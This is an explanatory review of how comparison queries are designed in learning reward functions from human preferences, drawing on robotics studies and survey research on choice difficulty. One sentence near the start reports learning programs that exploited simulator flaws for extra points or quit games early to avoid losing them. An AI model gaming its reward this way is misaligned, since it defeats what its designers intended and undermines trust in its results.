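# Query design and interpretability in learning from human preference comparisons

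## How does a system learn from comparisons, and what makes a comparison interpretable?

In preference-based reward learning, a machine works out what a person wants from the choices that person makes. In each comparison query, the system shows the person two or more options, such as two ways for a robot arm to move or two answers from a chatbot, and the person picks the one they prefer. The system uses these choices to estimate the person's reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score, and can then search for behaviour that scores well.

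Researchers took up reward learning because rewards that engineers write by hand often go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists programs that exploited flaws in a simulator to collect extra points and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Many preferences also vary from person to person. In an example from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), users differ on how fast a household robot should move when it clears plates and how close it should pass to obstacles.

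A person could also demonstrate the task. But a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, and people do not always demonstrate the behavior they want. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did themselves. A person can pick the better of two finished options without being able to demonstrate either. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced the idea of learning from such comparisons in 2011. It later became a standard step in training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

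### Features, weights and the difference between two options

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. A feature is any aspect of an option that the system can measure, and four features affect the reward in this simulation: the arm's height above the table, the tilt of the cup, the distance to a laptop and the distance to a person. The table also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, but the distances to these objects don't affect the reward.

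Write Φ(A) for the list of feature values of path A, usually summed over every moment of the path. The reward weights, w, are a matching list of numbers: how much each feature counts for this person, and in which direction. The reward of the path is then

R(A) = w·Φ(A),

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Someone who wants the cup low, level and well clear of both laptop and person has negative weights on height and tilt and positive weights on the two distances. Only the proportions among the weights affect which path scores best, so researchers usually limit the length of w to 1.

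This linear form assumes that an extra centimetre from the laptop is worth the same at five centimetres as at fifty, unless an engineer has designed the feature to be nonlinear in distance. It also requires a set of features, which most of the robotics work takes as given, so that only w has to be learned.

When a person compares path A with path B, anything the two paths share cancels out. The comparison depends only on the feature difference, Ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B), and the gap in reward between the paths is w·Ψ. Suppose two paths have the values below, on scales from 0 to 10, and only two sets of weights are still possible.

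| Feature | Path A | Path B | Ψ | Weights 1 | Weights 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tilt of the cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Distance to the laptop | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Distance to the person | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Path A stays farther from the laptop, and path B stays farther from the person. Weights 1 describe someone who worries mostly about the laptop, and Weights 2 describe someone who worries mostly about being bumped. This is a multi-feature query because the paths differ in more than one feature. It would be a one-feature query if they differed only, or almost only, in distance to the laptop.

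### What one answer teaches

People sometimes pick the option that they value less, especially when there is little between the two. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(the person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·Ψ)).

With no gap in reward, the probability is 50 percent. A gap of 1.2 raises it to 77 percent and a gap of 3 to 95 percent. Some versions multiply the gap by a number that is higher for more reliable people. This is logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs, which is how the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* present it.

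Before the query, Weights 1 and Weights 2 are equally likely. Under Weights 1 the gap is 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2, so the person would pick A with probability 0.77. Under Weights 2 the gap is −1.2 and the probability is 0.23. Suppose the person picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the probability of that answer under it, which gives 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.385 and 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115, and then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. Weights 1 now has a probability of 0.77 and Weights 2 has 0.23. If the person picks A again on a second query with the same feature difference, the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08, whereas picking B would return both to 0.5.

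A person who never erred would have eliminated Weights 2 with the first answer. Errors slow learning, but they also carry some information. Kaufmann and colleagues note that how often someone errs depends on how strongly they prefer one option, while flawless answers reveal only the order of preference. No answer to this query could change the estimate of how much height and tilt matter relative to each other, because their entries in Ψ are zero.

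With real weights there is no short list of candidates, so programs draw a sample of weight vectors and update that. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, and it still rests on the assumption that each answer depends only on the query and on fixed weights. Bıyık and colleagues cite support for the choice model from psychology and neuroscience. But Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research in which people form their preferences partly while answering, tire during the session, and respond to the order and framing of the questions. The model is a workable approximation, and its accuracy may depend on the query.

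One answer to a two-option query carries at most one bit of information, enough to settle an even choice between two candidates. The coffee answer reduced the uncertainty between the two sets of weights from 1 bit to about 0.78, a gain of only 0.22, even though the query separated them better than many other pairs of paths would have. Learning therefore takes many queries. In a driving simulation from the Stanford slides, the car drove erratically before any queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

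Since human answers are slow and expensive to collect, most systems in this field choose their queries actively. They score many candidate pairs by a rule that estimates how much an answer would teach the system, then show the best one. This selection can be slow. Participants in one study by Bıyık and colleagues waited about 45 seconds for each query, and several complained. Active selection also may not help, since Kaufmann and colleagues point to experiments in which random queries did about as well.

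### Measuring progress

To compare methods, researchers need a number for how close the learned weights have come to the true ones. In the robotics work this is often the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

alignment = (w_true · w_learned) / (‖w_true‖ ‖w_learned‖).

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. When a system is still uncertain among many candidate vectors, its score is the average of their scores. The cosine between Weights 1 and Weights 2 is 0.64, so if Weights 1 are the true ones, the score is 0.82 before the first query, 0.92 after one answer in favour of A and 0.97 after two.

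Bıyık and colleagues used the score to measure how many comparisons one demonstration can replace. Simulated users gave one demonstration and then answered 10 queries. Without the demonstration, reaching the same alignment took 30 queries in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a reaching arm.

However, the score can overstate how well a system will choose. In the coffee example, a system fully confident in the wrong candidate would still score 0.64, because both candidates agree about height and tilt, but it would choose the path that this person likes less. Calculating the score also requires the true weights, which nobody has for a real person. Some studies with people instead ask participants whether the resulting behaviour suits them. Merker and colleagues told participants which four objectives to pursue, so that a correct answer existed.

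### Four meanings of an interpretable query

The noisily rational model has no term for how hard a query is to understand. If coffee path A is also one unit higher than B and tilts one unit less, Ψ becomes (1, −1, 2, −2) and all four features differ. Under Weights 1 the two additions cancel, so the gap is still 1.2 and the predicted chance of picking A is still 77 percent. A pair that differs only in laptop distance, by about 1.7 units, gives the same probability. These questions are equally easy under the model, but people may find it harder to compare two videos of a robot arm when they have to track four features at once.

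Bıyık and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a query may be more interpretable when one feature dominates the difference between the options, and they built a penalty based on that idea. But "interpretable" can mean at least four things here, and a query may have one of these qualities without the others.

**The person can see what differs.** In an example from the same paper, a robot learning the right speed asks a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. In theory, this splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the two movements look identical to the person, who can only guess.

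**The person can decide.** Someone who cares equally about the laptop and their own space, with a weight of 0.5 on each, can see that one of the original paths A and B passes close to the laptop and the other passes close to them, but can't choose between the two. The reward gap is zero, so the model predicts 50 percent, as it does for two paths that look the same. A larger difference helps when the person can't see the difference, but doubling every entry of Ψ wouldn't help this person choose, because the reward gap would still be zero.

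Some systems offer an "about equal" button, which Bıyık and colleagues model with a minimum perceivable difference in reward. Because the threshold applies to reward and not to features, the button covers both "I can't see any difference" and "I can't choose". Their user study measured these separately by asking participants, after each query, to rate how easy the choice was and to answer yes or no to whether they could tell the options apart.

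**The person knows why the system is asking.** One participant in another of their studies found it tricky to infer the queries' purpose and wanted the system to communicate it somehow. The system could explain it in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot states which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, before it requests new demonstrations. In their work on comparisons, Merker and colleagues had 12 participants separately rate how easy the queries were to answer and how well they understood the queries' purpose. This is sensible, since a choice can be obvious even when the reason for offering it is unclear.

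**The person can tell what the system has learned.** Queries suggest to the person what the system knows, but they can be misleading. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that already has a good estimate of where to stack the dishes and is unsure only how high to carry them. The query that teaches it most about height may compare a path that stacks the dishes properly with one that stays high and never stacks them. A person who sees this query will conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking.

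A comparison can also be clear to the person but useless to the learner. If two paths both stack the dishes while alternating between high and low, the person can easily tell that the question is about height. But if the paths have the same average height, the system learns nothing from the answer. A designer therefore has to specify both clarity and usefulness as requirements to get both.

A reward model is interpretable if people can understand the scoring rule it learned in training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains the preferences of reward models for text, in part by making small edits to a response so that a suspected mechanism shows more or less strongly. The coffee robot's reward is easy to read because it is just four signed numbers, and this would be true even if every query behind it had baffled the person who answered. A large neural network could learn from very clear queries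 and still end up with a reward that nobody can inspect.

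## What happens to people's answers when several features differ at once?

Under the noisily rational model, people answer one-feature and four-feature queries equally reliably if the reward gap is the same. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from outside robotics. Researchers in health economics, marketing and transport have run surveys with very similar questions for decades, and some have varied how many features differ between the options.

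### How a discrete choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, also known as choice-based conjoint analysis, a respondent sees two or more options side by side in a table and picks one. The rows of the table are attributes, which correspond to features, and each takes one of a few levels. In an example from *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026), respondents decide which of two equally expensive medical interventions the government should pay for. One row gives the chance of success (33, 66 or 100 percent) and another gives the frequency of side effects (often, rarely or never).

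*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that the method treats a person's overall judgement of an option as the sum of separate contributions from its attributes. Researchers estimate those contributions from the choices, usually with a model closely related to the noisily rational model.

Even a small survey has far too many possible questions to ask them all. In an example from *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025), four attributes with two or three levels each produce 54 different options and 1,431 pairs. Researchers have to choose a few of these pairs, and they usually choose for statistical efficiency, meaning how precisely the weights could be estimated if people answered every question equally reliably. This favours pairs that differ in many attributes, because an answer gives no information about an attribute on which the options match.

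People may answer some questions less reliably than others. *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off between statistical efficiency and behavioural efficiency, which other researchers call response efficiency. Behavioural efficiency covers how consistently people answer, how many questions they can get through and how many people finish the survey.

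Researchers can simplify a question through attribute overlap, which means giving the options the same level on some attributes. This moves a survey from multi-feature queries towards one-feature queries. When the list of attributes is long, researchers may also use partial profiles, in which each question shows only some of the attributes and respondents treat the options as equal on the rest. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* describes a survey in which each question compared treatments on five of eight attributes, with the other three listed above it as the same for every treatment. The protocol in *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* includes four of 14 attributes in each question.

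### Does holding attributes equal help?

In the most informative trial of overlap, Jonker and colleagues randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five groups and asked each person 21 questions about which of two health states was preferable. Each state had one of five severity levels on each of five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In two groups, the states differed on all five attributes in every question, while in the other three groups they matched on three attributes and differed on two. The researchers also varied the presentation, using plain text, shades of purple that darkened with severity, or highlighting on the attributes that differed.

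| Attributes that differ | Presentation | Dropped out during the questions | Relative consistency | "I could easily choose" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plain | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| 5 | Shades of purple | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| 2 | Plain | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| 2 | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

Relative consistency is the number that multiplies the reward gap in the choice model. Overlap alone raised it by a third. If respondents in the first group would pick the better of two options 77 percent of the time, that increase would raise the figure to 83 percent, and overlap with either kind of colour would raise it to about 88 percent. Colour without overlap kept more people in the survey but did not change consistency. This makes sense if colour mainly helps people find the two rows that differ, because without overlap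 all five rows differ and people can't skip any.

The ease ratings in the last column don't track consistency very well. People who saw highlighted differences found it slightly harder to choose than people who saw similar questions in plain text, but they answered more consistently. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* notes that researchers often assume a complex question also feels difficult. Here, a designer who relied on ease ratings alone would have chosen plain text over highlighting and gotten less consistent answers.

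Jonker and colleagues estimated consistency from a statistical model rather than by asking the same question twice. The estimate assumes that the average weights were the same in every group, but they differed slightly. Without overlap, respondents put extra emphasis on the first and last rows of the table, and overlap spread their attention more evenly. Allowing for such shifts made little difference to the consistency results. Dropout may have hidden some of the benefit of overlap. The people who left were older and somewhat less educated on average, and more of them left the hardest version, so the respondents who remained there were probably better than average at answering.

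*An experiment on simplifying conjoint analysis designs for measuring preferences* (Maddala, Phillips and Johnson, 2003) reports an earlier trial in which 353 respondents each answered one of two surveys about HIV tests. In one survey, all six attributes could differ between the options, and in the other, an average of two were the same. This overlap did not significantly improve consistency or efficiency, or reduce perceived difficulty or fatigue, although several results leaned in the expected direction.

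Differences in size and design could explain why the two trials seem to disagree. Maddala and colleagues had about a tenth as many respondents, and people in their simpler survey still had to weigh about four differences at a time, compared with two in the Dutch one. Jonker and colleagues also deliberately chose a demanding questionnaire to leave room for improvement. They suspect that a small amount of overlap does too little, but that their own design may have had too much, because an answer gives no information about the attributes that match. Nobody has established the best amount, which depends on whether the extra consistency makes up for the lost information.

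Maddala and colleagues did find signs that the two surveys produced different preferences. A later comparison at four HIV testing sites in San Francisco, *Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity*, found that the effect of personal characteristics on willingness to pay differed between the two designs. Such differences are a bigger problem for reward learning than noise, because collecting more answers averages out noise but doesn't show which design came closer to what people want.

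Survey designers already rely on the favourable result, and the bowel disease protocol cites it as a reason for including some overlap. Replications are harder to find. The survey company Sawtooth Software was still trying to confirm the benefits in a 2024 conference talk, *Complete Level Overlap with Color Coding*.

### Number of differences, conflict and closeness

A question can be hard because many features differ, because some differences favour A and others favour B, or because the options are close in overall value. Questions in statistically efficient surveys tend to have all three properties. Designers avoid pairs in which one option wins on every feature, because these provide little information about trade-offs, and look for pairs that a typical respondent would find nearly equal.

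In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) measured the combined effect in 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and the size of the differences between levels. Respondents became less consistent as statistical efficiency rose, regardless of the number of attributes. The usual efficiency calculations leave out this loss of consistency, though we can't tell from these experiments whether conflict or closeness in particular caused it.

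The evidence on how the closeness of the options affects people's answers is mixed. *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1999) measures the complexity of a choice by its entropy, −Σ P ln P, where P is the predicted probability of choosing each option. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all are equally likely. The paper applies this measure to ten existing data sets, including yogurt purchases, commuting in São Paulo and hypothetical moose-hunting trips, with three to nine options per choice.

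Complexity affected the noise in people's choices in eight of the ten data sets. In four of those, noise was greatest at moderate complexity and lower when complexity was low or high. In the other four, choices became steadily less noisy as complexity rose, contrary to what one might expect. People may try harder when a choice is difficult. Alternatively, the errors may shrink because the options are almost equally good, or those data sets may have contained too few easy choices to show the rising part of the curve. The model also gave everyone the same tastes, so some of the measured noise may have been disagreement between people.

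Entropy can't measure how the number of differing features affects people's answers, because for a two-option query it depends only on the reward gap. The one-feature and four-feature coffee queries therefore get the same score.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, separate conflict from closeness. They propose that the ease of a comparison depends on the reward gap as a share of all the differences that a person has to weigh up. In the notation of the coffee example, with k standing for each feature in turn, the ratio is

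|w·Ψ| / Σ|w_k Ψ_k|.

Advantages and disadvantages cancel in the numerator, while the denominator adds up their sizes. The ratio is 1 when every difference favours the same option and 0 when advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly. The table shows the ratio on four coffee queries for a person with Weights 1, who cares mostly about the laptop.

| Query | Ψ (height, tilt, laptop, person) | Reward gap | Sum of all differences | Ratio |
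|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop distance differs | (0, 0, 1.7, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Two features conflict | (0, 0, 2, −2) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Four features conflict | (1, −1, 2, −2) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| Four features all favour A | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.9, 0.7) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

The noisily rational model predicts 77 percent for every row. Under Shubatt and Yang's account, the query with four conflicting features is the hardest, and the query whose four differences all favour A is as easy as the one-feature query.

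To test this, the researchers used questions with right answers, so that they could tell mistakes from differences in taste. Participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer with known data use, and could earn a bonus for saving the customer money. The plans had two, three or four kinds of fee. The researchers collected an average of 37 choices on each of 662 problems and repeated some problems later in the survey. When one plan was better on every fee, or close to it, people changed their answer about 5 percent of the time. At the lowest ratios, they changed it more than four times as often, made more mistakes, took longer and felt less sure. All of these patterns persisted when the researchers controlled for the difference in cost between the plans, so similar costs can't explain them.

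The number of differing features may still matter by itself. The phone-plan model captures about 70 percent of the predictable variation in choices, which leaves room for other influences. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) found that the more attributes people saw, the less a political candidate's gender affected their choice. The experiment divided 1,200 American respondents into five groups and asked them to choose between pairs of candidates. One group saw only the candidates' gender and age, and other groups saw four, six or eight attributes.

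That trend rests on five data points and has more than one possible cause. People may have paid less attention to each row, or they may have stopped using gender as a clue to a candidate's policies once the policies were on the page. Attention probably doesn't fall evenly across rows, which matters because a learner needs the relative sizes of the weights. If every weight shrank by the same proportion, the learner would lose only some reliability.

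### Why people make more errors

The phone-plan experiment suggests that people make mistakes because of the arithmetic involved in trading features off. Its participants had the facts they needed to work out how much each fee mattered, so they couldn't have been unsure of their own preferences, but they still went wrong more often when the fees conflicted. Limited working memory is another possible explanation. The OECD, in its account of the method, warns that people can handle only so much information while making a decision. However, neither Jonker and colleagues nor Shubatt and Yang measured memory, and a table keeps every value in view.

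People also cope with a hard question by ignoring part of it, which survey researchers call attribute non-attendance. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues found in *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* that either overlap or colour coding alone raised the number of attributes people considered to three out of five, and that using both raised it to four.

In the extreme case, a person decides by one feature alone. Suppose someone cares about both the laptop and their own space but looks only at the laptop, because it's the easiest thing to check. Whenever the options differ in laptop distance, that difference decides their answer, and the system will wrongly infer that they don't mind being bumped. More queries like these will only make the system more confident in that error. If some queries hold the laptop distance equal, the person has to look at something else,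 and the system can start to learn about the other features from their answers.

Jonker and colleagues found no sign of fatigue over 21 questions. Consistency didn't decline in any group, even when all five attributes differed, although a few background questions had broken up the series. They did find a warm-up effect, but only in the groups without overlap, where the first three answers were about a fifth less consistent than the group's average. Robot studies often ask only 10 or 20 questions, so a warm-up effect could influence a fair share of their data.

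Uneven reliability can also bias the learned weights, as Swait and Adamowicz warn for choice models generally. In the coffee robot example, suppose that a person's true reward gap is 1.2 both in a set of queries about the laptop and in a set about height. The height queries involve more conflict, which cuts the person's consistency by a quarter. The person will pick the better path 77 percent of the time in the laptop queries and 71 percent in the height queries. A system that assumes constant reliability will estimate the height gap at 0.9 and give height too little weight.

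### From tables to robot videos

Respondents in these surveys get a lot of help that a person watching a robot doesn't. The table tells them which features to consider, gives the value of each one and puts matching values next to each other, but they still miss things. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, researchers interviewed Australian adults as they answered questions with colour-coded rows. Some skipped any attribute whose colours matched, and some just counted colours. Others overlooked a difference in the number of years a health state would last, and explained that this part of the table had no colour or no heading. Without this help, people comparing videos of a robot can certainly miss a difference of a few centimetres.

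Holding features equal is also harder with a robot than in a survey, where the designer can change one row and leave the rest alone. A robot arm that swings wide of the laptop may also rise, tilt the cup or come closer to the person, so most one-feature queries in robotics only approximately isolate one feature. When two paths have the same total height but only one bobs up and down, the viewer sees a difference that the system has scored as zero. The viewer may also react to something that isn't in the feature list, such as how close the arm comes to the bowl.

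In the Dutch trial, about half of the total gain in consistency came from adding colour to overlap. A plain pair of videos has no such colour cue, so a robot designer who only holds features equal should perhaps expect the smaller gain from overlap alone, unless the interface also highlights what differs.

A one-feature query could be worse on video in one respect, because people often can't see which option is better on that feature, as with the robot that moves at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Shubatt and Yang's ratio is 1 for any one-feature query, however small the difference, because their model is meant for settings where people can easily tell which option is better on each attribute. The problem arises even in writing. The Dutch words for "slight" and "moderate" health problems are so hard to tell apart that an official valuation study ranked them in the wrong order on three of the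 five attributes. When several features change together and all favour the same path, the difference may be easier to see than a small change in one of them.

Motivation also differs. Jonker and colleagues note that only 1 percent dropped out of a similar study with a scientific panel, whose members earned more per survey. People in a laboratory, or teaching a robot they will live with, are less likely to give up than members of a commercial panel, so the reduction in dropout probably won't carry over.

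The finding that conflict between features makes queries harder seems the most likely to apply to videos, because weighing a gain against a loss takes effort in any medium. The percentages seem less likely to apply. Two clips played one after the other, or two long texts, strain memory far more than a table does, which could make multi-feature queries harder than they were in the surveys. But viewers may also judge a movement as a whole instead of considering its height, tilt and distance separately, in which case the number of differing features might matter less than it does when a table lists them one by one.

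## Do standard ways of choosing queries produce questions people can answer?

A robot usually picks each query during learning, so its scoring rule determines which comparisons people see. Robotics researchers have mostly used two rules. The older one, volume removal, can give its highest score to a pair of options that nobody could choose between. The newer one, information gain, avoids such pairs because it accounts for human error, but only for the errors that the noisily rational model predicts.

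### Volume removal

When the person in the coffee example picked A, the two candidates' probabilities added up to 0.5 before they were rescaled to total 1. Volume removal counts the missing 0.5 as volume that the answer removed, and picks the query whose answer will remove the most on average. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes a more cautious version, which scores each query by the answer that would remove less and picks the query with the highest score.

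This rule would work well if people never made mistakes. Each candidate would predict one answer with certainty, the removed volume would consist of the candidates that the answer ruled out, and the best query would split the candidates in half. When people do make mistakes, an answer can remove volume without ruling out any candidates. For example, if every candidate gives both answers a 50% chance, either answer halves every candidate's share, and rescaling then restores the original shares.

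Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a query gets the best possible score. Let p be the predicted chance that the person picks A, averaged over all the candidates. Answer A then has probability p and removes 1 − p of the volume, while answer B has probability 1 − p and removes p. The expected volume removed is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is never more than 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when p = 1/2. If both options are the same path, then w·Ψ = 0 for every w, every candidate predicts 50 percent, and p = 1/2. So showing a person the same path twice is a global optimum. With K options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared average probabilities. That can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and K identical options reach it. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, whereas the formula that the programs compute averages first. Identical options reach the same bound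 either way.)

Robots that used volume removal still learned. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search procedure, which often stops at one of the score's many local peaks instead of reaching the global peak, where the question is useless. The search could still stop at nearly identical pairs, and the researchers used the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second to illustrate the kind of question volume removal tends to produce.

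A theorem also guarantees that using the rule to choose one query at a time removes nearly as much volume as planning the best sequence would. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that we can infer little about learning from this guarantee, because it applies to volume before rescaling.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. The same quantity can be written in terms of the answer:

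information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w).

H is the entropy that Swait and Adamowicz used, here with base-2 logarithms, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, given their own weights, averaged over the weights that are still possible under the learner's model.

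The table compares the two rules on five queries. The second row is the original coffee query.

| Predicted chance of picking A | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under every candidate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 77% under half, 23% under half | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 90% under half, 10% under half | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
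| 99.9% under half, 0.1% under half | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 99% under every candidate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |

Volume removal ranks the first four queries equally. Information gain ranks the coin flip lowest and the near-certain disagreement highest. In the near-certain disagreement, each person finds the choice obvious, but the learner can't predict it. Anyone could answer the last query, but it is as useless as the first because the learner can already predict the answer.

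Bıyık and colleagues stress that this result requires no added bonus for easy questions. A noisy answer teaches less, so a rule that correctly measures learning will avoid questions that tend to get noisy answers. The calculation takes at most a constant factor longer than volume removal.

The second term is an average, so a query can score well and still be impossible for a particular person to answer. Someone who cares equally about the laptop and their own space can't choose between the coffee paths, however decisive the other candidates would be.

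Queries also tend to get harder as the learner gets closer to the right weights. Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights on laptop and person to either 0.55 and 0.45 or the reverse. Under each candidate, the original coffee pair now has a reward gap of only 0.2 and the person has a 55 percent chance of picking the option with the higher reward, so the answer provides less than 0.01 bits of information. Even a pair that differed by the full 10 units on both distances would provide only 0.16 bits. A query that separates two similar candidates has to offer options with nearly equal reward under both, so the person will probably be nearly indifferent.

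The case for information gain rests on experiments. The 2019 paper stated a theoretical guarantee that choosing queries one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence, as with volume removal. The 2020 version withdrew this claim because the mathematical property behind it holds for a fixed list of queries, but not when each query depends on the previous answers.

### What happened when simulated and real people answered

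Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated environments: an abstract linear system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal past an obstacle. For each environment, they drew 100 random sets of reward weights to serve as simulated users. To choose each query, the program searched 500,000 randomly generated pairs for the best one.

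Information gain reached a higher alignment score with the same number of queries in all four environments. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its queries, especially early on, which fits the point about queries becoming harder later. Information gain still did better when the program designed paths from scratch, instead of choosing them from the random pool, in three of the environments.

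However, the simulated users made errors according to the noisily rational model, which information gain also uses to predict errors. These experiments show how much choosing queries by information gain helps if the model is right, but they can't show whether the model is right.

The researchers recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. To encourage consistent answers, they first asked participants to rank the features, which were described in plain language. Participants then answered 30 queries in each task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one.

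On a seven-point scale, people rated the information-gain queries as easier than the volume-removal queries in all three tasks. Volume removal gave each person several pairs that looked the same to them. Information gain produced significantly fewer of these pairs in the driving and tossing simulations, but the difference wasn't significant with the physical Fetch robot, where there were fewer participants and the researchers had simplified the arm's movements. After the two simulations, participants watched the best behaviour under each set of learned weights, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. The researchers left Fetch out of this comparison because finding its best path took too much computation.

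This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal, and that it also improves the final behaviour. It's weaker evidence that information gain produces easy questions, because volume removal is such a poor baseline. In the simulations, random queries led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. The study with people had no random queries, so much of the improvement in ease may come from avoiding near-duplicates.

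The study also didn't measure whether people understood why the robot was asking. The participant in the researchers' other study who found the purpose of the queries tricky to infer had been answering volume-removal queries, and Bıyık and colleagues took the comment as a sign of how difficult those queries can be. Choosing queries by information gain may or may not make their purpose easier to infer.

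Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, call information gain the state of the art but argue that it wastes questions because it treats uncertainty about every weight as equally worth removing, even when the weight hardly affects behaviour. If the laptop sits in a corner that few paths approach, a robot could spend many queries estimating a weight that rarely affects what it does.

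Their alternative lets the designer specify what the reward will be used for, such as ranking paths correctly, and scores queries by how closely the remaining candidate rewards would agree for that purpose. It did up to 85 percent better than earlier methods at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. This makes better use of people's time, but the method still needs a model of how people answer, and any mistakes in that model carry over.

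### What an "about equal" answer adds

Bıyık and colleagues also tested queries with the "About Equal" button. With δ as the minimum difference in reward that a person can perceive, their model predicts:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·Ψ)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B),

where P(B) is the same as P(A) with the sign of w·Ψ reversed. When δ is 0, nobody ever answers "about equal" and the formula for P(A) turns back into the ordinary model. The researchers set δ to 1 in most of their simulations, which gives these probabilities:

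| Reward gap in favour of A | Picks A | "About equal" | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

At a gap of 1.2, forced choices are wrong 23 percent of the time. Adding an "about equal" button cuts this to 10 percent, but also replaces many correct choices with "about equal".

The "about equal" button fixes the worst fault of volume removal. With three possible answers, a query scores highest when all three are equally likely on average. Two identical options no longer get the highest score, because people call them equal nearly half the time. But the highest-scoring queries are now ones that people will call "about equal" a third of the time, so the rule still doesn't select for easy choices. In the simulations, the button improved volume removal a great deal, but learning was still faster with information gain in every environment.

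The button could speed up learning by preventing wrong guesses or by providing "about equal" answers, which indicate that the reward gap is probably small. To separate these effects, the researchers reran the simulations and discarded every "about equal" answer. Learning slowed in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks but barely changed in the linear system, so the answers themselves were informative in most tasks.

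People surely differ in how large a gap has to be before they notice it. In another simulation, each user had a threshold between 0 and 2 that the learner didn't know. Queries with the button still beat forced choices, although less clearly than when the learner knew the threshold.

All of this comes from simulated users, since the study with real people offered only forced choices. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) has some data from real users, who found comparisons with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than scale feedback, in which a person also indicates how strongly they prefer one option. This may be more because scales are hard to use than because the "About Equal" option helps, since no group answered plain two-option queries. Scale feedback also did better on some quantitative measures, so the easier format did not clearly teach the system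 more.

### Later ways to avoid unreliable comparisons

Another way to handle a near-tie is to let the person skip it. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes distinguishability queries, which show two pairs of behaviours at once. The person says which pair is easier to tell apart, then gives a preference within that pair only.

This format also lets the learner infer something about the strength of a preference, whereas an ordinary comparison gives only its direction. If someone finds the first pair easier to compare, the learner infers that the reward gap in that pair is larger. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most. They expect the format to reduce mental effort, but it may not, because the person has to watch four behaviours to give one preference.

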